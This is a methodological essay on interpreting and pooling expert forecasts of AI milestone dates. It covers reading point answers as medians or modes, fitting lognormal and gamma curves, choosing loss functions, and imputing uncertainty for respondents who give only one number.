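Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve question about people's own earnings four months ahead could be read as means, medians or modes. The answers failed as means and medians but passed as modes. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US output, which come largely from statistical models, passed only as means. Passing is weak evidence, since it only means that the data didn't rule a reading out, and the answers of younger people on below-median incomes fitted no measure of centre. But experiments also give the mode reading some support. In one that the researchers cite, participants who had to sum up a distribution in one number most often chose the mode. In another, from 1964, people judged modes and medians well but struggled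 with means.

The evidence suggests that a number from a model is probably a mean, while a number that a person gives offhand may well be a mode. Most of the ECB's forecasters said that theirs was a mean, but they are professionals, and many have models. For growth or inflation, the mean, median and mode are often close together because the distribution is roughly symmetric. Waiting times are skewed, so the three can be further apart, and no one can run these tests on a milestone that happens only once.

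### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

People also round their answers. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, used each person's answers to many questions in a large American survey to infer how coarsely that person rounded. Someone who only ever answers 0, 50 or 100 is rounding far more than someone who sometimes says 35 or 62. Manski and Molinari then treated each answer as an interval, with wider intervals for people who rounded more coarsely.

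Dates may also be rounded. F's "thirty years" could stand for anything from 25 to 35, and E's "six" for 5.5 to 6.5. If both numbers are medians with B's spread, the six-person average for year 10 stays between 39% and 41% across these ranges. Rounding matters much less here than the choice between median and mode.

For yes/no questions, analysts should take particular care with answers of 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argued that some people write 50% to mean that they have no idea. An analyst who can still reach the respondent should ask, "Do you think the two outcomes are equally likely, or are you just unsure?" Otherwise the analyst should keep the 50%, since the respondent may have meant it, but flag it and pool the answers both with and without it.

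### Turning public statements into dates

The best-known attempt to code loose predictions of AI began with 257 statements dating from the 1950s onwards. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, counted 95 of them as timeline predictions and gave each a single "median AI" date. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that this took judgment calls, such as deciding whether a speaker who said "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. He used only dates the speaker had predicted, or the midpoint of a range.

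That restraint is sensible, but it still leaves a lot open. "Within thirty years" could become 30, as an end date, or 15, as the midpoint of a range starting now. If the speaker meant that she was 90% sure it would happen by then, and her spread is like B's, her median is 10.

When a source collected the views of several experts, Armstrong used the median expert's view, as he explains in *AI timeline predictions*. A whole survey could therefore count as one entry, the same as a single person's remark. The list also included Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by. An old entry records what someone thought at the time, and its date is the only sign of that.

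AI Impacts (2015), which later recoded the list, did not assign a median to every statement. Someone who disagrees that human-level AI will exist in 2050 may also disagree that it will exist in 2065, so her statement puts no upper limit on her median date.

The choice of statements to include also changed the result. When AI Impacts corrected the list, partly by removing entries that did not seem to be about general AI, the mean of the "median" dates moved from 2040 to 2046, even though the remaining statements were interpreted the same way.

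One of the best-known findings in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The error came to light because others could check the coded data, which is a good argument for publishing the original wording beside every coded date.

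### When the number is a share of votes

An analyst can also mistake what a number measures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match to reality. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these predicted shares of the panel as the probabilities that the average expert gave to the scenarios.

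Critics objected that the experts had not been asked for a probability. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should one who is 99% sure.

Two experts can both answer 23% for "rapid" while holding very different beliefs. One might be certain that the panel will split, with 23% choosing "rapid", 49% "moderate" and 28% "slow", which gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. The other might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. The second expert answers 23% only if she reports the mean of the possible shares, because her median and mode are both zero.

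One of the report's authors, writing in a personal capacity, defended the probability reading. Asking people to predict their colleagues' later judgment gives a vague scenario a checkable result, so the institute can reward accuracy. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but the share matches a probability only if the panel will be close to unanimous and respondents report means, and the answers don't show whether either condition holds. The institute's corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

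Election forecasts produce the same confusion. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of a two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 89%. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) found that voters judge the closeness of a race differently when shown a probability of winning rather than an estimated vote share.

### A rule for coding

The analyst should settle on the coding rule before seeing the pooled result. The rule below interprets each number from the respondent's wording and treats it as a median only when the wording is unclear.

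| What the speaker said in 2026 | Main reading | Alternative to test |
|---|---|---|
| "Even odds by 2040" | Median of 14 years | None needed |
| "About 2040", or just "14 years" | Median of 14 years | Mode, or mean if the number came from a model |
| "Within 14 years", "by 2040 at the latest" | 90% quantile | Median |
| "It could come as early as 2040" | 10% quantile | Mode |
| "Between 2035 and 2045" | 10% and 90% quantiles | 25% and 75% quantiles, since people's ranges are usually too narrow |
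| "Not by 2040" | Less than 50% by 2040, with no centre | Leave out of the pool |
| "40% of experts will say it has happened" | A share of votes | Leave out of the pool |

The median is the default partly because it lies between the mode and the mean when waiting times are skewed like these, which limits the error if the respondent meant one of those instead. It also stays finite when there is a modest chance that the event never happens, and it marks the same point whether the analyst works in years or in logarithms. For individuals, the evidence on offhand answers makes the mode a more important alternative than the mean. An analyst who knows that a respondent was quoting a project deadline should treat the number as a deadline instead of following the table.

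Two people should code the statements separately, and the sensitivity check should include both readings where they disagree. How much spread to put around each centre is a separate decision. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) uses past errors for GDP, but a one-off milestone has no past errors to use.

E and F each gave only a single number, so the analyst treats 6 and 30 years as their medians under the rule. Using B's spread for both forecasts, the panel's chance by year 10 is 40%. The analyst should also report that the chance is 33% if E and F both meant their most likely year.

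## Fitting a curve to respondents who gave several points

Respondents A to D each gave three dates, but not the same three. To estimate the panel's probability by year 10, the analyst has stated probabilities only from A (90%) and D (10%). B and C did not give a figure for year 10, so the analyst reads theirs, 42% and 17%, from curves fitted to their answers.

Large surveys need curves for the same reason. As Adamczewski notes, each AI Impacts survey asks about a set number of years from the day of the survey, so the calendar years change from one round to the next. The fixed-year questions also stop at 40 years for HLMI but at 50 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues explain that this difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey and that they kept it for consistency. AI Impacts also uses fitted curves to combine the fixed-year answers with the fixed-probability ones. An analyst with one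 question in one format may do better to report the raw answers, since any curve adds assumptions that the respondents never made.

Some answers don't fit any cumulative curve. Of 17,793 answers, Grace and colleagues removed 555 because the probabilities fell for later dates. They removed another 117 in which the probabilities added up to 100%, all from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who answers 20%, 30% and 50% for three successive dates has probably divided 100% among three periods, and means cumulative probabilities of 20%, 50% and 100%. They also dropped 568 incomplete answers. A small panel would lose too much data by dropping incomplete answers automatically, since two points are enough to fix a simple curve.

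### Respondent C by hand

Respondent C gave 10% by year 8, 50% by year 20 and 90% by year 50. Each date is 2.5 times the one before, so a lognormal curve fits all three exactly.

The centre of the curve is the median, 20 years. The spread comes from the 90% point, which on any bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the centre. On the logarithmic scale, C's 90% point lies ln 2.5 = 0.916 above the centre, so the log standard deviation is 0.916 / 1.2816 = 0.715.

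We can now calculate the probability for any other year. Year 30 lies (ln 30 − ln 20) / 0.715 = 0.57 standard deviations above the centre, which corresponds to a cumulative probability of 71% on the bell curve. Year 10 lies 0.97 standard deviations below the centre, which gives 17%.

### Two parameters and three points

The lognormal has two parameters (adjustable numbers), a centre and a spread. Each point a respondent gives is one equation that the curve has to satisfy. Two parameters can satisfy two equations, but they satisfy a third only by coincidence. C's answers all fit one curve because they were invented to do so.

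The *gamma* distribution, which Grace and colleagues used, is another two-parameter family of curves for waiting times, with a thinner late tail than the lognormal. A gamma curve through C's 50% and 90% points gives 17% by year 8, where C said 10%. One through C's 10% and 50% points gives 96% by year 50, where C said 90%.

The gamma fits other respondents better. The median fixed-probability answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve through the last two points gives 9% by year 5, close to the stated 10%, while the lognormal gives less than 3%. Adamczewski knows of no strong argument for imposing any particular family on these answers, and the earlier analyses did not justify their choice of the gamma.

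### Measuring how badly a curve misses

When a curve can't match every point, the analyst chooses the curve that minimizes a *loss function*, a formula that adds up the errors. The earlier analyses of the AI Impacts data used squared error on the probabilities, which is the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over the three points, where *p* is the probability the respondent stated at a date and *q* is the fitted curve's probability at that date.

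Adamczewski plotted a sample of these fits, from middling to bad. The middling ones were acceptable. In the worst 15% or so, the gamma curve closely matched the 50% point and either the 10% or the 90% point, but missed the other by a wide margin. One respondent had put the chance at 90% by 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), and the fitted curve put it at 99.98% (about 7,000 to 1).

When a curve cannot closely fit all three of a respondent's points, minimizing squared error often means fitting an outer point poorly. No curve can rise above 100%, so overshooting a stated 90% adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the total squared error. Fitting 60% where the respondent said 50% adds the same amount, though it is a much smaller change of opinion.

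Adamczewski recommends the *log loss* instead:

L = −Σ [*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

At each point, the log loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches 100% if *p* is below 100%. The increase over that minimum is more than 25 times as large when *p* is 90% and *q* is 99.98% as when *p* is 50% and *q* is 60%. In his refits, using the log loss removed the extreme misses and left most of the other curves nearly unchanged.

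He justifies the formula only informally, and it treats each date as a separate yes/no forecast although the three overlap. It may also make sense to measure the miss in years when the respondent was asked for years, preferably in logarithms, because otherwise a miss at year 150 far outweighs one at year 5. His public code (*espai*, posted on GitHub by tadamcz) offers squared error in years as a third option, along with five families of curve.

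### Curves that pass through every point

A more flexible curve avoids the compromise. Adamczewski's preferred fits use interpolation, which draws a smooth curve through every stated point. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it, which is a drawback for an analyst who has to defend a new panel's results. Adamczewski has published the fitted curves for the AI Impacts data, so others can reproduce his results, and a free web tool shows how the curves behave.

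One public alternative is Reich Lab's *distfromq*, an R package that joins the stated quantiles with a smooth curve that never falls and takes the two tails from a standard family of distributions. With waiting times, a normal tail can put some probability before today (almost 2% for the tail through C's 10% and 50% points). Working with the logarithms of the years prevents this.

The crudest method joins the points with straight lines. An R function described on RDocumentation does this and limits outcomes to the range between the lowest and highest stated values. For respondent C, that would rule out any outcome before year 8 or after year 50, though C gave each of those periods a 10% chance.

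A better fit, still simple enough for a spreadsheet, uses two pieces of lognormal curve that meet at the median. For the answers 5, 20 and 50 years, the log standard deviation is ln 4 / 1.2816 = 1.08 below the median and 0.715 above it. The curve passes through all three points, gives 26% by year 10, and keeps the same spreads beyond the outer points. The density jumps at year 20, but the cumulative curve is continuous. This is probably the best default for a small panel, since anyone can check it.

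### When the choice of curve matters

In the 2023 AI Impacts data, these fitting choices made little difference to the pooled result. Adamczewski replaced the loss function, then the gamma distribution, and the pooled curve hardly moved. None of the many other variations he ran had a dramatic effect. This is probably partly because most of the individual fits were acceptable to begin with. But some of the misses looked biased in one direction, and he says he doesn't fully understand why they had so little effect on the pool.

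One respondent's fitting error affects the average more in a small panel than in a large sample. If a fitted curve turns one person's 90% into 99.98%, the plain average rises by 1.7 percentage points in a panel of six and by 0.006 points in a sample of 1,714. But a large sample doesn't cancel the errors when they all go in the same direction.

The fitted curve is also less reliable in the tails than in the middle. C's lognormal curve gives 0.06% by year 2. A straight line from 0% today to 10% at year 8 also agrees with everything C said, but it gives 2.5% by year 2, about 40 times as much. The difference is hard to see on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for a very early arrival. That person would do better to ask C about year 2 directly.

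When a respondent's answers stop short of 50%, the analyst's choice of curve family can change even the headline 50% date. Suppose someone gives the median fixed-year answers for FAOL, which were 0% by year 10, 2% by year 20 and 10% by year 50. A lognormal curve through the last two points reaches 50% around year 229, while a gamma curve through the same points reaches it around year 160.

A curve can fit a respondent's answers exactly and still be badly wrong if the respondent has two scenarios in mind. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that current methods will be enough. If they are, she expects the milestone in about 5 years, and if not, in about 60. With a log standard deviation of 0.4 around each date, her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 3.6, 17 and 84 years. A single lognormal curve passes through all three, so its error is zero under every loss function. Yet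 it puts 34% of the probability between years 10 and 30, where she puts 4%. No fitting method can detect this mismatch from those three numbers. Asking her to place chips in bins would reveal it, as would asking how likely the milestone is between years 10 and 30.

### Curves that level off below 100%

The lognormal and the gamma both climb towards 100%, so neither leaves room for "never". If π is the respondent's probability of never, and G(*t*) is the chance that the milestone has come by year *t* given that it comes at all, her curve is

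F(*t*) = (1 − π) × G(*t*)

and it levels off at 1 − π.

Suppose D still says 10% by year 10 and 50% by year 40, but answers "never" for 90% and puts the chance of never at 30%. The analyst divides the two stated probabilities by 0.7, which gives 14% and 71%, and fits G to those. The fitted G is a lognormal with a median of 25 years and a log standard deviation of 0.85. Multiplying G by 0.7 gives D's full curve, which passes through both stated points, reaches 67% by year 100 and never rises above 70%. An ordinary lognormal through the same two points would give 80% by year 100 and 93% by year 200.

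This assumes that D's 50% already accounts for the chance that the event never happens. If D meant "50% by year 40, if it happens at all", the analyst should skip the division.

If a respondent ticks "never" without giving a probability, that probability (π) could be anywhere between 10% and 50%. The chance by year 100 is 74% if π is 15% and 55% if it is 45%, so it is worth writing to D for the number. Estimating π from three dated points is a poor substitute, because three points can't show whether the curve has reached a real ceiling or is still rising slowly.

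Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100,000,000 years and report in the preprint that their results were insensitive to the value. But fitting by squared error on the probabilities would produce the same insensitivity by ignoring the answer. If someone says 10 years, 40 years and "never", the best-fitting gamma curve goes through the first two points and has a squared error of only 0.01 on the third. The curve reaches 90% around year 105 and is practically at 100% a few centuries later, although the respondent said it would never reach 90%. Any other enormous number in place of 100,000,000 would give the same curve.

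### Answers of exactly 0% or 100%

Respondents often give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. When the 2023 survey asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073, more than a quarter of respondents said 100%, according to Adamczewski. A lognormal or gamma curve never reaches 0% or 100% at any date after today, so the analyst has to decide what these answers mean.

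One commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the survey, noted that at least a quarter of the experts gave full automation a 100% chance by 2103. Another replied that nobody would write 100% to mean 90%, so these experts must be overconfident. The point about 90% is fair, but someone might well write 100% to mean 99.6%. The survey also never asked about 2103. The figures for that year come from fitted curves, so part of the certainty comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

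A sensible first step is to treat an extreme answer as rounded. If a respondent's other answers are whole percentages such as 37%, her 100% means at least 99.5% and her 0% means less than 0.5%. If she answers only in tens, the limits are 95% and 5%. The analyst fits the curve to her other points and checks whether it stays within the limit. For the FAOL answers above, the lognormal gives 0.4% by year 10, which rounds to 0% in whole percentages, so the curve needs no change. If the curve falls outside the limit, the analyst can use the limit as the third point.

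If a respondent really means 100%, their curve must reach it at a fixed date, and interpolation can produce such a curve. Changing one person's answer from 99.5% to 100% moves a plain average of six people by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But under a rule that averages odds, a single literal 100% can make the pooled forecast 100% regardless of the other answers, so the analyst should record which answers were exact and which limits replaced them.

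## Supplying the uncertainty that point-only respondents left out

The coding rule turns E's and F's answers into medians of 6 and 30 years. Pooling also requires knowing how far from those medians each respondent thinks the milestone could fall, which neither said. An analyst can leave the two out, treat their numbers as certain, or add a spread around each number (an *imputed spread*). The spread can come from the other respondents, past errors or the analyst's own judgment.

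The table compares three treatments under a *linear pool*, the plain average of the respondents' probabilities at each date.

| Treatment of E and F | Chance by year 3 | Chance by year 10 | Even-odds date | Chance of taking over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.9% | 40% | 13.8 years | 14% |
| Take the numbers literally | 4.0% | 43% | 13.8 years | 9% |
| Borrow the others' typical spread | 7.3% | 40% | 13.7 years | 14% |

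An analyst who publishes only the even-odds date would not notice that the choice of method matters, because E's and F's numbers happen to balance, with E's well before the panel's centre and F's well after it. If F had also said six years, the even-odds date would be 14 years with both respondents left out, 6 with both numbers taken literally and 10 with borrowed spread.

The chance by year 3 changes most because it depends mainly on two people. Of the 7.3% in the last row, E contributes 3.3 percentage points, A contributes 2.9, and the other four together contribute about one. If E's estimate of six years is taken literally, she gives no chance by year 3, so her 3.3 points disappear. Leaving out the point-only respondents also removes her points, but A then counts for a quarter of the panel instead of a sixth, which makes up some of the loss. By year 10 the effects are smaller and partly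 cancel. The literal reading raises E's chance from 73% to 100% but lowers F's from 9% to zero.

### Leaving them out

Dropping E and F is easy to explain and adds nothing that a respondent didn't say, but it assumes that people who gave ranges hold much the same views as people who didn't.

Forecasters also skip rounds, so economists who combine forecasts from the ECB's survey often drop most of the panel. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) starts with 103 forecasters, removes everyone who missed more than four surveys in a row, and keeps 18. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) keeps 14 of over 100. These cuts make the methods workable, but they leave only the most regular participants, who may not think like the others.

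Dropping respondents also makes a repeated survey hard to interpret. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) warns that standard pools can move when the set of contributors changes, even if no new information has arrived. Suppose A writes only "five years" next year instead of giving her range. If the analyst drops her along with E and F, the panel's chance by year 10 falls from 40% to 23%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the analyst keeps all three and gives them borrowed spread, it falls only to 38%.

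One alternative is to replace a missing forecast with the average forecast of people whose past scores were similar, as *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* does for the 18 forecasters it keeps. This method supplies both the centre and the spread. E has already given her centre, so replacing her whole answer would discard the only information she gave.

Predd and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, studied a similar problem for event probabilities. Plain averaging needs every expert to answer every question and to give probabilities that are consistent with one another, and real experts often do neither. Their method keeps much of the simplicity of averaging but lets experts choose which events to assess.

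Averaging whatever answers exist for each question can produce impossible forecasts. Suppose an optimist gives a milestone a 70% chance by year 10 and says nothing about year 20, while a sceptic gives it 40% by year 20 and says nothing about year 10. Averaging the available answers gives 70% by year 10 and 40% by year 20, but the chance of reaching a milestone can't be lower by the later date. If the analyst moves the two numbers as little as possible (by squared distance) to satisfy that constraint, both become 55%.

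If E's answer is read as a median, it gives a 50% probability that the event happens by year 6 and no probability for any other date. Her probability for year 3 can then be at most 50%, but her answer doesn't narrow it further. An analyst who wants a figure for year 3 still has to get the spread of her forecast from another source.

### Taking the number literally

Read literally, E's number is a *point mass*, with all her probability on year 6. The pooled curve jumps there from 15% to 32%.

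Forecasters who describe their uncertainty report a lot of it, even over short horizons. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) finds that respondents to the ECB's survey spread their probability over nearly six bins on average when forecasting growth and inflation only a year or so ahead. People who gave only one number for a much more distant event are therefore unlikely to be completely sure of it.

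Point masses are a poor choice even in a linear pool, and they cause worse problems under some other pooling rules. They are useful only as a limiting case, because they give the lowest chance by year 3 that is consistent with E's and F's medians.

### Borrowing a spread from the others

The simplest repair is to give E and F the typical spread of A to D. The four log standard deviations are 0.541, 0.857, 0.715 and 1.082. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives 0.823. E's 80% range then runs from 2.1 to 17 years and F's from 10 to 86. (Working in logarithms keeps both ranges out of the past, as it did when rescaling stated ranges.)

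This treatment assumes that E and F are about as uncertain as the people who gave ranges. In this panel, respondents who gave later dates also tend to be less certain, so one typical spread may be too wide for E and too narrow for F. A straight line fitted to the four spreads against the logarithms of their medians gives E a log standard deviation of 0.59 and F one of 0.96. Using these values lowers the chance by year 3 from 7.3% to 6.1% and raises the chance by year 10 to 42%. Four people are too few to establish a trend, but in a survey of hundreds an analyst should check for one.

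Borrowing a spread also copies any errors in the stated ranges. *How Informative are the Subjective Density Forecasts of Macroeconomists?* reports that ECB forecasters' distributions differ considerably in how well they perform, so a typical spread reflects both good and poor judgment. If people generally give ranges that are too narrow, as the executives in the stock-market study did, the ranges assigned to E and F will also be too narrow.

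Analysts can correct for this if they know how overconfident people are. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, describe an *inflation factor*, which multiplies the distance from an expert's median to each outer quantile. A factor above 1 means the expert was overconfident. A factor of 1.5, applied to the logarithms of B's quantiles, widens B's range from 4 to 36 years to 2.3 to 62 years.

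If the analyst widens any of the ranges, they should widen everyone's. Widening only the imputed ranges would make E and F look less certain than the rest of the panel only because they gave a single number.

### Learning the spread from past errors

A forecaster's past errors are usually better evidence of her uncertainty than other people's ranges. If her year-ahead growth forecasts have been off by two percentage points, her next one probably needs a margin of about that size, however confident she feels.

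Krüger and Plett built prediction intervals for economic growth and inflation from past forecast errors. They took forecasts published as single numbers, subtracted each from the later outcome, and estimated how the errors grew with the time left until the end of the target year. The method doesn't require knowing how the forecasters arrived at their numbers. For German growth, a forecast made in mid-September needs a margin of about 0.35 percentage points either way for the current year and about 2 points for the next.

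For German growth, the simplest version's 80% intervals contained the outcome 79% of the time. For the United States, Krüger and Plett compared their intervals with ones from the forecasters' own averaged distributions. The forecasters' intervals contained the outcome 86% of the time, but they were about 75% wider for inflation and scored worse overall. Part of the extra width comes from averaging the distributions, though averaging the forecasters' quantiles instead did no better overall.

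This is evidence that stated ranges are not always the best source of spread. The method also uses a lot of data. The German set has 1,307 forecasts, but they cover only 32 target years, and forecasts for the same year tend to have similar errors. In the pandemic year of 2020, errors for growth fell far outside the intervals.

When a question has no history, an analyst can look at errors on other questions. In *A Meta-Data Informed Expert Judgment Aggregation and Calibration Technique*, Feldman (2016) combined two databases of expert medians with known outcomes and expressed each error as a ratio, a measure that suits waiting times. The ratios followed different patterns for physical quantities and for probabilities. Feldman also compared nine ways to combine the estimates and put bounds around them, and no method was best on every criterion.

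Applying errors from such a database to AI dates means assuming that people misjudge a date decades away by about the same factor as the quantities in the database. Past AI forecasts can't settle whether that is true, because many have no outcome yet. If someone said in 2016 that a milestone was five years away and it still hasn't arrived, the guess was too short by a factor of at least two, but nobody knows the final factor. An analyst who uses only the milestones that have been reached will miss many of the forecasts that were much too early.

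### Bayesian predictive synthesis

*Bayesian predictive synthesis* is a more formal way to learn from past outcomes. The analyst imagines drawing one value from each forecaster's distribution, then uses a formula called a *synthesis function* to calculate how likely each outcome is, given those values. Averaging over all possible draws gives the combined forecast.

Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, explain what happens when a forecaster gives only a number. The number enters as a point mass, so every draw from it is the same. If the synthesis function takes each draw at face value, the combined forecast is still made of spikes. Their version puts a normal curve around each number instead:

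*p*(*y*) = *w*₀ *h*₀(*y*) + Σₖ *w*ₖ N(*y* | *x*ₖ − *β*ₖ, *τ*ₖ²)

Here *y* is the outcome and *x*ₖ is the number from forecaster *k*. The bias *β*ₖ is how much that forecaster tends to overestimate the outcome, and the variance *τ*ₖ² measures the size of the errors that remain after the analyst removes the bias. The curve *h*₀ is the analyst's own baseline forecast, for cases where all the forecasters are far from the outcome. The weights add up to 1 and can change with the forecasters' numbers.

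Borrowed spread is a special case of this. If the analyst works in logarithms and uses no baseline, no bias, a weight of one sixth each and a *τ* of 0.823, the formula gives E and F the same curves as in the first table. The method's main advantage is that it estimates *β* and *τ* from outcomes. If people like E had named dates that were, on average, too early by a factor of 1.5, *β* would be −0.41, E's curve would centre on 9 years instead of 6, and her chance by year 3 would fall from 20% to 9%.

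Matano and Irie tested the method on old revenue forecasts for two cinemas, the Brattle and the Harvard Square. Before each programme, one expert had given three quartiles for the revenue, plus an "astonishingly low" and an "astonishingly high" figure. Matano and Irie treated these last two as the 1% and 99% quantiles, and fed all five figures into the formula as if each were a separate point forecast. They used the first 24 programmes at each cinema for the baseline, the next 52 at the Brattle and 42 at the Harvard Square to train the model, and the remaining 26 and 21 to test it.

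The comparison method fitted a normal curve to the expert's five figures without learning from the past. On a typical test programme, the best version of the synthesis gave the actual revenue about 12% more probability density than the normal curve did at the Harvard Square, and about 2% more at the Brattle. A version with an older type of weight did worse than the normal curve at the Brattle.

These gains are modest, and the test differs from a panel. The five numbers were one person's quantiles, so their rough positions in the distribution were known, whereas E's and F's numbers are best guesses from different people. Matano and Irie also say that success depends critically on the analysts' starting assumptions, or *priors*, for the weights. Some of the estimates stayed very close to their priors, even with dozens of outcomes to learn from. A single AI milestone has no such outcomes, so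 the priors would determine *β* and *τ* completely.

### Judgment in place of a track record

If assumptions determine the answer, the analyst should choose them openly. Clemen and Winkler (1993), in *Aggregating Point Estimates*, developed a Bayesian method for this. A decision maker states what she believes about the sources of information, including how they are related, and the method turns the sources' point estimates into a full distribution. Earlier work had modeled the sources mainly from historical data. They apply the method to an example about health risks from ozone.

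For E, the analyst might ask herself how far off a forecast of six years from someone like this could be. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the truth lies within a factor of three either way, the log standard deviation is 0.86. That number is still a judgment, but anyone can see it and argue with it.

How the sources are related matters even more if the analyst treats the answers as repeated measurements of one date. The panel's six medians have a geometric mean of 14.3 years. Suppose each median has a typical error of 0.823 on the log scale and the analyst starts with no view of the date. If the six errors are independent, the 80% range for the true date is 9 to 22 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the respondents read the same papers and watch the same trends, the range is 6 to 32 years. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence could become very confident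 just by asking more people who share the same sources of error.

Hartley and French report that early Bayesian models treated experts as interchangeable, didn't check their calibration, and often produced very narrow distributions. A linear pool avoids one cause of that narrowness because it never treats agreement between experts as extra evidence.

A *hierarchical* Bayesian model can be used more cautiously, to estimate only the missing spreads. It treats each respondent's spread as one draw from a distribution for the whole group. The people who gave ranges show what that distribution looks like, and the model gives E a range of possible spreads instead of a single typical value. (Hartley and French's own model needs three quantiles from every expert, so it would need this extension to handle E and F.)

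With the four known spreads and a standard uninformative prior, the model gives an 80% interval of 0.45 to 1.32 for E's log standard deviation. Across that interval, her implied probability of the event by year 3 ranges from 6% to 30%. Averaged over all possible spreads, it is about 18%, close to the 20% from simple borrowing, so the pooled probability stays at about 7%.

The model's main advantage here is that it shows how little four people's ranges indicate about a fifth person's. With hundreds of respondents, it could also let the spread depend on the median date or the person's field. But it still assumes that the point-only respondents belong to the same group as everyone else, which can't be tested without ranges from some of them.

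### Doing without a spread

The analyst can avoid the problem by pooling only medians, since everyone has one. The panel's medians are 5, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 40 years, and their median is 16. This gives E and F the same weight as the others, and the analyst only has to assume that the single numbers from E and F are medians.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports most of its headline results this way. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The charts also include bands showing the spread of the experts' medians, which the paper warns are not confidence intervals. The bands show disagreement between experts but leave out each expert's own uncertainty, which accounted for 49% of the total variation on the questions where experts were asked for it.

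The same mistake is easy to make with the small panel. Two of the six medians fall within ten years, but that doesn't mean the event has a one-in-three chance of happening by year 10. None of the medians falls within three years, yet A alone gives the event a 17% chance of happening by then.

Reporting bounds is more informative. The analyst tries every spread that seems reasonable for E and F and reports the highest and lowest results.

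| Spread allowed for E and F | Chance by year 3 | Chance by year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from A's spread to D's | 5.6% to 8.6% | 38% to 43% |
| Anything at all, if 6 and 30 are their medians | 4% to 21% | 35% to 51% |

The spreads for E and F should be varied separately. A wider spread lowers E's chance by year 10 and raises F's, so changing both together hides most of the uncertainty. If both get A's spread, or both get D's, the pooled chance by year 10 comes out between 40% and 41%.

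The bounds in the second row require almost no assumptions, but a range of 4% to 21% may be too wide to guide a decision. The bounds in the first row are useful only if A's and D's spreads mark the limits of what is plausible, which is again a judgment about people who didn't answer.

### Are people who give one number different?

Any method that takes a point-only respondent's spread from other people depends on whether those who give only a number are as uncertain as those who give a range. Point-only respondents could plausibly be more or less uncertain. Someone may give one number because she is so unsure that a range feels like guesswork, or because she is sure enough that a range seems pointless. She may also just be busy, in which case the missing range is little evidence of how uncertain she is.

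Predd and colleagues note that experts may prefer to assess only the events they feel comfortable with. If the same is true of ranges, people who skip them are probably less certain than those who give them, so borrowed spreads will be too narrow. The effect on the panel could be large by year 3, when the chance is 11% if E and F are twice as uncertain as the others on the log scale and 5% if they are half as uncertain. By year 10 it is about 41% in both cases.

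Economic surveys provide only indirect evidence. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* found that none of the 103 ECB forecasters took part continuously from 1999 to 2019. Gaps are therefore common, but this finding doesn't separate forecasters who missed a round from those who gave a point forecast without probabilities. An analyst can't use it to tell whether the second group is more or less certain than other forecasters.

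There is better reason to take point-only respondents' central numbers seriously. Clements found that forecasters' point predictions were more accurate than the centres of their own distributions, which suggests that a number is no worse for lacking a range. For AI, though, the source of the number may matter, since AI Impacts found earlier predicted dates in public statements than in surveys.

The best test is to collect some of the missing ranges. An analyst with a large panel can choose some point-only respondents at random, press or pay them to give two more numbers, and compare their spreads with everyone else's. Random selection matters, and so does getting answers from most of those chosen, because people who reply to a general reminder may be the ones who already had a range in mind.

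In a repeated survey, the same person will sometimes give a range and sometimes only a point forecast. The analyst can compare her point forecasts in the two kinds of round to see whether she omits the range when her views have shifted. Once outcomes are known, the analyst can also compare the errors of point-only forecasts with those of forecasts that included a range, over the same horizon. If the point-only forecasts have larger errors, they need wider spreads than the rest of the panel's.

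Comparing the centres is easier, but the analyst learns nothing about spread from it, and in a small panel she learns almost nothing at all. E and F have the second-earliest and second-latest of the six medians, so there is no sign of a difference. Even if theirs had been the two earliest, that would happen by chance one time in fifteen.

Survey designers can avoid the problem by choosing at random who is asked for only a single number. Whether a range is missing then doesn't depend on the respondent, so it is reasonable to fill it in using the ranges other respondents gave. Asking everyone for only a single number, as Murphy and colleagues do for some questions, also removes the difference between respondents, but it leaves no ranges to use.

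### What to do for AI dates

If E and F don't answer follow-up questions about a distant AI milestone, the analyst should keep them in the pool with a borrowed spread, and publish that spread and the bounds beside the result.

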